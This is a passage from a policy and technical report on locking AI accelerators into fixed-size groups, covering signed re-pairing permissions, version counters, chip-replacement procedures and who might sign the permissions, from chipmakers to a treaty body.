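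Attackers could also target the messages that change the cap. O'Gara and colleagues list broadcasting instructions to chips to raise their limits as one possible attack. A forged instruction of this kind could affect every chip that received it, rather than only the chips named in a forged membership list, unless the designers made each message valid only for particular chips.

### A new list for each job

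The signer could instead approve a new membership list for each job that combines chips from different groups. Every list would stay within the cap, and the signer would know which chips are in each cluster. This gives the signer more control than an adjustable cap and wastes less hardware than fixed groups.

The difficulty is the number of requests. If every job needed a signature, an operator like ByteDance would send about 8,500 requests a day, compared with nearly nine a day for failures in the fleet of 1,000 groups. Many jobs would fit inside existing groups and need no permission, but in the 48-chip example, one job in four crosses a group boundary. At ByteDance's rate, that would still be more than 2,000 requests a day.

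No office could examine so many requests by hand, and customers would not wait days for a job to start. A computer would have to approve them automatically, so the signing key would have to be available at all hours on a connected machine, where an attacker could more easily misuse it. The signer would also learn when each cross-group job started and how many chips it used, which cloud customers may consider confidential. The exchange of chips between groups would remain possible unless the signer limited how often an accelerator could change groups.

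For most clouds, well-chosen group sizes seem better than lists for individual jobs. An operator could choose among a few approved sizes when it buys the hardware, fill the gaps with small jobs, and ask for re-pairing when chips fail or when demand changes for months at a time. Lists make more sense for a research center that runs a few long jobs, because one signature might cover weeks of work.

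### Moving, renting, splitting and merging groups

Moving a whole group does not require re-pairing, because the accelerators keep their keys and membership list and can authenticate one another again after technicians reconnect the cables. The designers would have to ensure that the move does not trigger the lock's tamper detection and disable the chips. The authority does need a report of the new location, and the owner may need an export license if the group crosses a border.

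Renting part of a group to a customer changes even less, because the chips stay where they are and the operator only divides the group. A government may still want to know who the customer is. The US Commerce Department has issued rules on remote access to AI chips, which Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was applying worldwide. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) names Malaysia and Singapore as the subjects of the rules. The rules concern the identity of the user, which a lock on the links between chips does not reveal.

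Splitting a group for sale is more complicated. If an owner sells 32 of 64 accelerators, both halves can keep working under the old list, although the buyer of half a rack would need switches to connect the chips. The authority needs only a report of where each half is. But the buyer will often want to add the 32 to accelerators it already has, and the seller may want to fill the empty places. Both require re-pairing. It would be sensible for the signer to issue two separate lists of 32 at the time of the sale. Otherwise the seller could later present its half as a damaged group of 64 and ask for 32 replacements.

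Merging the remnants of damaged groups always requires re-pairing, and it can restore many groups to full size. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, 1,000 groups of 64 have about 52,100 working accelerators left after four years, and hardly any group is still complete. The operator could assemble 814 full groups without buying any accelerators by dissolving about 186 groups and distributing their chips among the others. The signer would have to approve 814 new lists, reassigning about 9,700 chips in total. It would also need assurance that the chips reported as dead were out of use. Otherwise, the operator could have both the rebuilt groups and a hidden supply of working accelerators.

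### Verifying location

The usual way to verify a chip's location remotely is to time a signal. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge over the internet and calculates the chip's maximum distance from the delay before the signed reply arrives. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the server sends the challenge, the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

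Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the location accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to detect a rack that has moved to another country. It could also help a signer refuse a merger if some of the chips are in a different city from the rest. It cannot distinguish neighboring data centers or show whether someone has run a cable between two groups in the same hall.

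Nvidia already has a tool for this kind of reporting, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for US government audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use the tool. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so older chips would need another method.

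The main US legislative proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to be able to show whether a chip had been illegally diverted. The requirement would also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a single foreign country. US export law counts a change of user or use as such a transfer, so reselling half a group could qualify even if no chip left the building.

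The chip industry has disagreed about whether this is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's later decision to require its own tool somewhat supports Foster's account.

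In early December 2026, supporters of the Chip Security Act came close to getting its main idea into law. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The defense bill's text, published on December 8, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote within the week.

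The act would not limit the size of clusters or require locked groups. But it could get governments and chip owners used to reporting where each accelerator is, and a re-pairing authority would need the same records. The March version also lets the Commerce Department choose among methods, including periodic audits at the owner's site. For re-pairing, audits would be more useful than timed signals, because an inspector can compare the chips in a rack with its membership list and look for cables that should not be there. Rehman objects that periodic inspections give an owner time to move equipment before the inspectors arrive. The objection is strongest for cables, which a technician can unplug in minutes, so the audits would have to be unannounced.

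## What a re-pairing permission contains and how chips check it

No published design sets out a complete re-pairing permission, but most of the parts exist. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how chips could form an encrypted cluster. Two other designs by Petrie show how a chip can refuse an old or copied permission, and Intel runs a service that approves replacement processors in servers.

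### Seven steps to an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne's report is the second part of a study for ARIA, a British government research agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. The proposal adds a small "guarantee processor" to each accelerator, inside an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering. In the design most relevant to a lock, this processor sits on the data path into and out of the accelerator, so it can encrypt all outgoing data.

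The procedure uses two kinds of encryption. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message for a chip, but only that chip can read it. This is too slow for gradients. Symmetric encryption is fast, but the sender and recipient must first share a secret key. The chips therefore use the slow method once, to deliver keys for the fast one:

1. The operator declares the network, stating which device will send data to which others. Each device has a unique ID.
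2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices to which its chip must send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from an outside governance system or from a table stored on the chip.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key separately for each approved recipient and sends out the copies.
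6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the approved keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

The two options in step 3 lead to very different systems. In one, the chips send a request to an outside governance system, which returns the public keys and a certificate of approval and can set limits on bandwidth or time. The governance system therefore has a record of every cluster before work begins. But every new cluster needs its own request, so a large cloud might have to send thousands a day.

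Chips that use a local table need no outside contact. Petrie and Aarne expect the manufacturer would usually supply the table, as Nvidia already does for attestation checks on machines without an internet connection. For an international agreement, they suggest that each party monitoring the factories publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them. However, a table of all genuine chips would not limit cluster size, because any genuine chip could join.

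A locked group uses the local option with a much shorter table, since each chip stores only the keys of its own group. A re-pairing permission is a signed replacement for that table. The signer is involved when the group's membership changes, but not when a job starts.

A lock would need stricter checks than the seven steps require. In step 6, the approval check is optional, and decrypting a session key does not prove who sent it, since anyone can encrypt a message with a public key. For a lock, the sender would have to sign the session key, and the recipient would have to check the signature against its membership list every time.

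Each chip also uses the same session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who compromises one chip could use that chip's keys to read or forge traffic from the chips that send to it. A removed chip can likewise still decrypt the remaining chips' traffic until they generate new session keys, so they have to do this every time the group's membership changes.

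Some network switches do part of the calculation, such as adding up gradients as they pass through. Such a switch has to decrypt the data, so Petrie and Aarne would give it the same protections and keys as an accelerator. Replacing one would then need a permission too, unlike replacing a switch that only forwards encrypted data.

### The cost of encryption and the limits of current chips

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of its computing power. They assume about 75 operations per byte, of which 50 are for encryption and 25 for detecting altered data:

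900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3.4%

This is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Dedicated encryption circuits would leave the chip's ordinary computing units free and take up some space and power instead.

Nvidia now sells chips with encrypted links as part of confidential computing, a feature that hides a customer's data from the cloud company. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVLink traffic is unencrypted on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but encrypted on Blackwell for up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes extending this encryption to whole racks of the newer Vera Rubin generation.

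Measurements of the total slowdown from confidential computing vary. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that it reduced inference throughput on a Blackwell Ultra system by 1 to 7.5 percent. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports losses of 13 to 27 percent on the same generation of hardware, mainly from the encrypted path between the GPU and the host computer. Calculations inside the GPU ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed, and software changes recovered up to 92 percent of the loss in some runs. Neither test isolates the slowdown from encrypting NVLink, and neither covers training, which uses the links far more heavily. The 3 percent estimate is therefore plausible but untested for training, the workload that a lock is meant to limit.

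Encrypting the links between chips does not yet lock the chips into a group. On the B300 system that Yin and Wang tested, the host's software sets up confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The customer can verify the GPUs, but not the program that manages the links or the routes it has set in the switches. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both Nvidia engineers, told a conference in June that binding separate components into one trusted system was among the challenges they had faced. Without such binding, an attacker might substitute one component for another or relay messages between them.

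### The fields of a permission

The table shows an example permission, constructed for this report from the designs above and Petrie's license schemes. It authorizes replacing one chip in a group whose current list is version 7.

| Field | Content in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Group identity | A unique number for the group | Prevents another group from using the permission |
| Old list | The 64 public keys on version 7 | Confirms that the change starts from the list the chips now hold |
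| New list | 63 of the old keys and one new key | Replaces the old list |
| Version number | 8 | Lets chips refuse this and all earlier lists later on |
| Reason | Hardware failure | Gives auditors a record and lets the signer apply different rules to repairs, sales and mergers |
| Expiry | Seven days after signing | Limits how long an operator can keep the permission unused |
| Location, if required | The data center's address | Ties the approval to a site that inspectors can visit |
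| Signature | Covers every field above | Proves that the signer approved exactly this change |

The message is small enough for a technician to carry into an isolated data center on a memory stick. A common type of public key takes 33 bytes, so each list of 64 keys takes about 2 kilobytes. Keys that resist quantum computers, which Petrie and Aarne recommend for signing updates, would raise the total to perhaps a few hundred kilobytes.

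Chips can verify the signature and compare lists and numbers, but they cannot tell whether the stated reason is true or whether they are at the stated address. The signer has to verify both before signing. An inspector could later compare these two fields with what is in the building.

A permission could require signatures from several parties. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure for updating the guarantee processor, the chip accepts an update once it has valid signatures from at least k different approved parties. Chips could check a permission the same way, whoever the parties are.

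### Replacing one chip in a group of 64

Suppose chip 17 has stopped responding and resets do not help. A technician replaces it with a spare, which has a valid key from the factory but is not yet on the remaining chips' lists.

The operator's software requests attestation from the survivors and the spare. Each chip returns a signed statement with its identity, firmware version, current group and version number, and a fresh random number. The spare's statement shows that the spare belongs to no group. The operator sends the 64 statements to the signer, with any evidence the signer requires about chip 17.

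The signer checks that the 63 survivors and chip 17 make up version 7, and that the spare is genuine and on no other current list. It also checks that the new list has no more entries than the cap allows. If these checks pass, it records version 8 as the group's current list and signs the permission. The permission also includes the 64 random numbers, which add about a kilobyte.

The operator delivers the permission to all 64 chips. A survivor accepts it only if all of these conditions hold:

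- the signature is valid and the permission has not expired
- the group identity and old list match those in its memory
- the new version number is higher than the stored one
- its own key is on the new list, and the list is no longer than the cap
- the permission contains the random number that the chip generated

The spare has no old list to compare, so it needs a separate rule. It could accept a first list only while its memory shows that it belongs to no group. A chip from another group would first have to erase that group's list and report that it had done so.

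Each chip should then store the new list, advance its version counter and delete its session keys, in that order. If the power fails between the first two steps, the chip restarts on version 7 and can install the permission again. If the counter advanced first, a power failure before the chip stored the new list could leave it without a usable list.

The chips now repeat the seven steps using the public keys from version 8. Once they have exchanged new session keys, the fast links open and the job can restart from its last saved state. Each chip also signs a confirmation that it holds version 8, and the operator sends these confirmations to the signer. If a chip missed the permission, it cannot connect to the others, but the operator can deliver the same permission again without another signature.

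A chip that returns from repair may still have version 7 of the list in its memory when the group has reached version 10. It could install versions 8, 9 and 10 in order, but versions 8 and 9 may have expired by then. It would be simpler for the signer to issue a fresh copy of the current list for that one chip.

### A dead chip cannot confirm that it has left

If chip 17 still worked, the signer could withhold approval for a replacement until the chip had erased its list and signed a confirmation. When a technician swaps an eight-GPU board because one GPU has died, only the seven working GPUs can do this. A repair shop might later revive the dead one, or the operator might have reported a working chip as dead. In either case, chip 17's memory still holds version 7, a validly signed list that names all 63 surviving chips.

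The survivors therefore have to exclude chip 17. Once they hold version 8, they refuse a fast link to any chip that presents version 7. Chip 17 would still accept them as partners, but a link opens only if both ends accept. This protection requires no action by chip 17 and works even if someone repairs it years later.

The surviving chips must permanently refuse the old list, version 7. If the operator could return them to it, the operator could run the original 64 chips together and leave the spare free for other use, even though the signer's records place the spare in this group.

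The operator could also install the new list on only some of the chips. Suppose 31 survivors and a working chip 17 stay on version 7, forming a cluster of 32, while 32 survivors and the spare move to version 8, forming a cluster of 33. Neither cluster exceeds the cap, but the operator is running 65 accelerators while the signer's records show 64.

Petrie and Aarne discuss the same difficulty for updates in general, since an operator can decline to install one. They propose a license that the chip needs periodically and that specifies a minimum version. A chip that runs too long without a new license stops. For locked groups, the signer could take a milder approach and withhold the group's next permission until all 64 chips have confirmed the last one. This prevents the gap from growing with each repair, although it does not force an operator to finish the update.

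If technicians remove eight chips in one re-pairing and none erases its list, all eight still hold version 7 and accept one another. They can't connect to the chips still in the group, but they can work as a fast cluster of eight. This is a good reason to require a signed confirmation from every removed chip that still works.

### Counters and random challenges

A permission's signature never stops being valid, so chips need some other way to detect that an old permission is out of date. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) discusses this problem in offline licensing, a design in which an AI chip works only while it has a license from a regulator.

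Each license names one chip and contains a license number, an allowance of clock cycles and a signature. In Petrie's example, the allowance is 10¹⁵ cycles, or roughly a week of operation. The chip accepts a license only if the license number is higher than any it has used. It then records the number, counts down the allowance and halts at zero unless it has another license. A re-pairing permission would use the same rule, with a membership list in place of the allowance.

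The security of the rule depends on where the chip keeps the number. If the number is in ordinary flash memory, an attacker can copy the memory, use a license, and then restore the copy to use the license again. Signing the stored number does not help, since the restored copy also has a valid signature. Petrie suggests eFuses, which are tiny elements that a chip can change once, permanently. The H100 has protection against reinstalling old firmware, which suggests it already has secure memory for a counter. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits.

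If each new version of the list uses one bit and 5 percent of accelerators need replacing each year, a group of 64 would use about 16 bits in five years, so 100 bits would be enough for repairs. If the operator wanted a new list every day, 100 bits would last a little over three months. A fuse counter therefore suits groups that change only for repairs and occasional sales, but not clouds that regroup their chips for each job.

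Moving chips between groups uses up their counters faster. If a chip from a group at version 12 joins a group at version 7, it will reject the new group's version 8 list because its counter is already at 12. The signer could number that list 13 instead, but every existing member would use six counter bits at once. Alternatively, the permission could include a separate number for each chip.

Petrie also offers a method for chips without secure memory. The chip generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs an answer to that request. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes this the main design. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the accelerator, each generate a random 128-bit number and accept only a license made for that number. A number that long will almost certainly never repeat. Each block controls an essential function, such as addition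 or the routing of data, and stops it when its license's allowance runs out.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Ansari considers this redundancy the design's main strength, and says its main weakness is that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single boundary protecting them. To enforce a lock, designers could place such blocks in the circuits that control the links, although each block would also need access to a reliable copy of the membership list.

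Random challenges stop an operator from stockpiling permissions, because each permission works only for a request that the chips have just made. They also let permissions expire without a date. A chip can discard its random number after a set number of clock cycles, or whenever it loses power, which makes the matching permission useless. An expiry date needs a trustworthy clock inside the chip, which Petrie and Aarne include among their design requirements. The disadvantage of random challenges is that all the chips have to be running when the operator makes the request, and nobody can sign the permission in advance.

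A chip that uses challenges still needs the counter, because a challenge protects only the moment of installation. After a restart, the chip has to read its membership list from memory. If that memory is ordinary flash, the operator can restore version 7 without a new permission. The off-switch avoids this by setting the allowance to zero at every start and requiring a new license. In a locked group, this approach would require a request to the signer at every reboot, and rebooting is one of the most common remedies for GPU faults. A lock should therefore use a counter to track the current version and, if the signer wants to prevent stockpiling, a challenge when a new list arrives.

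Petrie also describes a block that has no random number generator and instead uses a counter made of antifuses, another kind of one-way memory. Daily licenses for five years would need about 2,000 bits, so a new chip could include a larger counter. But writing to antifuses takes a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might cut off. The chip should therefore read the counter again after each change and keep its fast links closed if the count has not changed.

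### Three rules

These checks have to enforce three rules:

- No group has more members than the cap.
- No chip belongs to two current groups.
- The signer's records account for every chip that has left a group.

Each chip can check the size of its group without help from other chips by counting the entries on its list, provided that the cap is in memory the operator cannot change. It can also avoid belonging to two groups at once by storing only one current list. But it cannot tell whether another chip on its list is also on a different group's list.

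Chips can still prevent oversized clusters if they compare their lists and open a link only when the lists are identical. If each chip checked only that the other's key was on its list, overlapping lists, such as A, B, C and B, C, D, would allow the same long chains as a per-chip limit.

These checks ensure that no cluster of chips joined by fast links exceeds the cap. Let Lᵢ be the list on chip i. A fast link between chips i and j opens only if Lᵢ = Lⱼ and both chips are on that list. All chips joined by a chain of fast links must therefore hold the same list, L, and be on it. The cluster has at most |L| members, and each chip has already checked that |L| does not exceed the cap.

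The guarantee assumes that the firmware is intact and that nobody has copied a chip's private key. It also applies only to a single moment. If the signer mistakenly put one spare on the lists of two groups, the spare could hold only one list at a time, but both groups would count it as a member. The signer therefore needs to have a register that shows one current group for each chip and to check it before every signature.

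No chip can enforce the third rule. The surviving chips can verify that chip 17 is off their list, but they cannot detect whether it has been destroyed or installed in another rack. The signer's register should therefore give every accelerator a status, such as active, spare, returned to the manufacturer, destroyed or missing. In the fleet of 64,000 accelerators with a 5 percent annual replacement rate, about 12,800 chips would leave their groups in four years. If they all still worked, they could form 200 more groups of 64, although the operator would need new permissions or a way around the lock to combine them.

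### Intel's service for replacement processors

Intel has a working system for a smaller version of the problem. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect selected programs and their data from the rest of a computer, including the owner's software. The protection relies on secret keys built into each processor. In a server with several processors, a program can move between them, so they all need the same keys.

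*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains the solution, which Intel first published in 2021. When the server first starts, its processors generate a shared set of platform keys and sign a record of which processors hold them. A registration service checks the record and issues certificates that let the server prove its identity to outsiders. A new processor must not receive the existing keys until the service has vetted it, and a processor that moves to another server must not keep using the old server's keys.

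According to Intel's documentation, when a technician adds or replaces a processor, the server's startup firmware detects that the processor lacks a valid copy of the platform keys, disables SGX and creates a request. Software on the server sends the request to the registration service, which checks that Intel made the processor, that nobody has revoked its certificate and that it is compatible with the rest of the server. The service then signs a membership certificate containing the new processor's public key.

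The server has to restart before it can use the certificate. The existing processors share the platform keys with the new processor only after they verify the service's signature and the new processor proves that it holds the matching private key. The new processor does not sign the request, but this proof prevents a different processor from using the certificate. Intel offers customers one interface for adding processors and another for registering new servers.

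The central exchange would also work well for locked groups, whose members could refuse a new chip until an outside body had signed a certificate for it and the chip had proved its identity. A re-pairing signer would need less access to secrets than Intel's service does. Intel's service receives the platform keys to issue its certificates, so Johnson and colleagues allow each server only one registration service at a time. A membership list needs only public keys, so the signer could approve a group without being able to read its traffic.

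The precedent is weakest for removing processors. According to Intel, removing a processor does not affect the remaining ones or the platform keys, so the service does not need to find out what happened to it. A locked group, however, would have to refuse a removed chip, and the signer would have to account for it. Intel's checks also cover a handful of processors in one server and do not limit how many servers an owner can combine.

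The owner's incentives also differ. A server owner uses SGX to assure customers that their data are safe, and if the service refuses a processor, the server can still run ordinary programs. A lock has to close the links even when the owner wants them open. Intel also lets owners avoid the replacement procedure with a factory reset, which erases the old keys and sets up the same processors as a new platform. This is harmless for SGX because the new platform cannot prove its identity until the service registers it. If accelerators had a similar reset, an operator could create new groups without permission, so a reset chip would have to keep its fast links closed until the signer approved a new list.

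## Who should sign the permissions

A lock on chip links is only as reliable as the body that signs the re-pairing permissions. A lax signer lets operators build up a stock of unaccounted-for chips, while a hostile one can gradually reduce a data center's capacity by refusing to authorize replacements for failed chips. The chipmaker, the government where the chips run, the exporting state, a treaty body or the operator itself could sign the permissions, but each has something to gain from doing the job badly.

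### The chipmaker

The chipmaker would need the least preparation to sign the permissions, since it already keeps the public keys of its chips and vouches for them in attestation checks. It also hears about many failures because customers return broken parts under warranty. Intel runs its registration service for replacement processors as their chipmaker.

The chipmaker could control the lock through firmware even if another party signed the permissions. Accelerators start only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and that firmware would normally specify whose permissions to accept. If the chipmaker alone can sign firmware, it can replace the signer's public key with its own, or remove the lock, in an ordinary update. Giving a government or treaty body the key for signing permissions therefore achieves little unless firmware updates that affect the lock also need outside approval.

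Commercial interest could make a chipmaker too lenient, since the operators it would have to refuse are its best customers, or too strict, since it profits from selling replacements. The example fleet of 1,000 groups needs about 3,200 replacements a year. At roughly $54,000 per GPU, a chipmaker that accepted only new accelerators as spares would protect up to $170 million in annual sales. It would have a similar reason to refuse to let operators merge damaged groups, because merging requires no new chips.

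Apple's handling of iPhone repairs shows that this worry is realistic. Apple paired parts such as the screen, battery and face-recognition camera with the individual phone, and its software had to approve a replacement before the part worked fully. If a technician moved a genuine Apple screen from one iPhone to another, the screen could lose some features and the phone could show a warning message. Apple said pairing protected security and safety, while repair shops complained that it pushed customers toward Apple's own parts and services.

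In March 2024, over Apple's objections, Oregon became the first US state to forbid manufacturers to use parts pairing to disable a working replacement part, reduce a device's performance or display misleading warnings. Colorado passed a similar ban that spring. In April 2024 Apple announced that it would accept used genuine parts in some iPhones, but would restrict parts from phones that their owners had locked or reported lost. A re-pairing signer could follow the same policy, accepting any genuine accelerator unless there is a specific reason in the records to refuse it. Oregon's law covers only goods for personal and household use, not data-center accelerators, but a legislature that required locked groups would have to keep its repair laws consistent with that requirement.

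Some operators design their own chips, including Google (TPUs), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei. If the chipmaker always signed, a cloud company that bought from Nvidia would need outside approval, while Google would approve its own requests. Google also supplies TPU capacity to AI developers that compete with it, and as signer it could delay their repairs. At a minimum, a company that runs chips it designed would need an independent signer for them.

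Many governments would see a chipmaker as an arm of the state where it is headquartered. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, including remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors or kill switches. A re-pairing key would openly give the company power over its customers' hardware, and the US government could order it to use that power. The United States would presumably object just as strongly to Huawei signing re-pairing permissions for chips in a third country.

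### The government where the chips run

Unlike any foreign signer, a national authority can identify the data centers in its territory from building permits and power connections, send an inspector the same day, and prosecute an operator that reports a working chip as dead. If the cap is a purely domestic rule, the national regulator is the obvious choice to sign the permissions.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a related arrangement in which each device needs a signed operating license from the government of the place where the owner plans to use it. They warn that the government could abuse this power over individual users. A government that signed re-pairing permissions could, for example, delay repairs at a cloud company that hosted its critics.

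In an international agreement, the greater danger is that the government signing the permissions would be too lenient, especially toward its own military or a favored company. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares licensing systems run by the inspected state, by the inspecting state, or by several parties together. If the inspected state runs the system, it can leave the agreement and keep full control of its hardware. That makes the agreement easier to accept but less able to survive a crisis.

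Other states could tolerate this arrangement only if they were sure of seeing every license. This is hard to guarantee for permissions, because a government could secretly sign an extra one. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that a party signed an update, but proving that it did not sign would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key. The chips could instead refuse any permission without a countersignature from a log open to all the states. But the log's keeper could then block repairs by withholding the countersignature, so it would in effect be a second signer.

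### The exporting state

For chips sold under export controls, the exporting state has the strongest interest in a working cap. The US Commerce Department already collects license applications that name the buyer and the intended use, and the Chip Security Act would give it better information about where the chips are. The department can punish a violation by stopping further sales. But it has no right to enter a foreign data center without the host's consent, so it would depend on the operator or the host government for evidence about dead chips.

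The exporting state gains bargaining power by refusing to sign. It could hold back repairs during a trade dispute unrelated to AI, or approve allies' requests with little scrutiny to help its own chip industry. Importing states would object to both. They would also notice that the United States had locked the chips it exported but not those in its own data centers.

Under the arrangement that Harack and colleagues call verifier-controlled, a state that leaves the agreement cannot obtain licenses for its hardware. They see some value in this as a credible commitment, especially if it is mutual, and compare it to the mutual vulnerability in nuclear deterrence. The comparison works only if each side holds keys to the other's chips. At present, Chinese companies want American accelerators, but American companies have little need for Chinese ones. A treaty could make the dependence mutual by locking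 both countries' chips, whoever made them.

Importers would also have to trust the design of the lock. Aarne and Petrie think rival blocs could build the protective enclosures around each other's chips. They reject this arrangement for the processor that checks licenses, because one bloc could plant a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

### A treaty body

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty with a technical body that could sign permissions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Their treaty would prohibit large training runs worldwide and confine every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to a declared, monitored facility. Article VII would let the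 technical body restrict the bandwidth and latency between chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training, which would give it the authority to require locked groups.

The body would also have much of the information a signer needs. It would monitor chip production, approve transfers in advance, and receive a register of the chips in each declared cluster, with their identifiers, locations and network connections. Governments would have to update the register at least every 90 days, which is too slow for re-pairing because a fleet of 1,000 groups at the 5 percent rate would replace almost 800 accelerators between updates.

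An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The Council could make new decisions only by consensus. It could delegate authority to the technical body, but each Council member could veto that body's decisions.

These provisions could produce two very different systems. If every permission needed a Council decision, both governments would have to approve it, and either could block the repair by not responding. If the Council delegated repairs, the technical body could sign unless one of the governments objected. Nobody can recall a permission once the chips have installed the new list, so the veto would be useful only if the body waited for objections before signing, which would lengthen the outage. Delegation seems far more practical for routine repairs. It would also match the draft's presumption of approval for chip sales between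 member states.

States outside the Council would have the most reason to object, because Washington and Beijing could block their repairs and they could not do the same. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states a collective key in systems of this kind. Military operators would object too, since repair requests show how many accelerators they have and how often the hardware breaks. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, which might help.

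Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement. A treaty body is therefore a long-term option, and any lock introduced before a treaty would need a different signer at first.

### The operator, within limits

The operator learns of a failure first and has the best evidence of it, but it would not refuse its own repairs and has a strong incentive to approve too many. It could still approve routine replacements if an outside signer set a limit in advance that the operator could not exceed.

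A sealed signing device in the data center could enforce the limit. Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for states, where a secure processor holds each signing key, numbers everything it signs, and prevents conflicting approvals. An operator's device could approve, say, eight replacements per group per year and refuse any more. At a 5 percent failure rate, eight would be enough for more than 99 percent of groups.

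A limit of eight replacements per group would let an operator with 1,000 groups make 8,000 a year, 4,800 more than it would expect to need. A second limit of 3,400 for the whole fleet would remove most of this excess and would still almost always be enough, if failures were independent and the 5 percent rate were accurate. A defective batch of chips could use up either limit early, and the operator would then have to apply to the outside signer.

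The chips would still reject any list longer than the cap, so a dishonest operator could not use the device to enlarge a group directly. But the operator could report healthy accelerators as dead and keep them, up to the number the limits allow. An exporting state might accept this risk for a company it knows well, but it would be very unlikely to accept it for an operator controlled by a rival government.

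### When refusing a repair becomes a sanction

Governments have restricted repairs as a sanction before. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions cut off the supply of aircraft parts, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supporting Russian airlines. The airlines kept flying partly by taking parts from other planes. Refusing to sign permissions would be harsher in this respect than an ordinary parts embargo, because an operator also needs a permission to move a working accelerator from one locked group to another.

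Refusing to sign would also take effect slowly, because existing membership lists stay valid and the surviving chips keep working together. Suppose an operator has groups of 64 accelerators, plans its jobs for 56 and loses 5 percent of its chips a year. If the signer refused every request, 99.6 percent of groups could still run those jobs after one year, 83 percent after two and 43 percent after three. The operator would have time to negotiate or find other hardware.

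This protection disappears if the signer can also cancel a current list, or if the chips need a fresh license every few weeks, because either power would let the signer stop a data center almost at once. The draft treaty would give the Council such a power, allowing it to disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. A lock meant only to limit cluster size does not need this power, and leaving it out would make the lock easier for importing states to accept.

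An early proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), suggested a comparable safeguard. Chips could always fall back to a permanently approved set of rules, such as one that limited only cluster size. This would prevent a regulator from using mandatory updates to impose ever more intrusive restrictions. In a locked group, the last valid membership list serves as this fallback.

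The usual reply to the sanctions objection is to remove the signer's discretion. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that participating states agree on in advance and chips enforce automatically from discretionary mechanisms, which let an authority restrict particular users' chips case by case. They doubt that chips could enforce every useful rule by themselves, because a program would have to recognize dangerous computations. Rules for re-pairing are much easier to write, because most of the signer's checks only compare keys and lists.

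Fixed rules would remove most of the signer's discretion, but some would remain in accounting for the removed chip. Somebody has to decide what counts as enough evidence that a chip is dead, and a hostile signer could keep asking for more. Hiding the operator's name from the signer would not help much, because the signer has to know where a removed chip is to check on it, and that location could reveal the operator.

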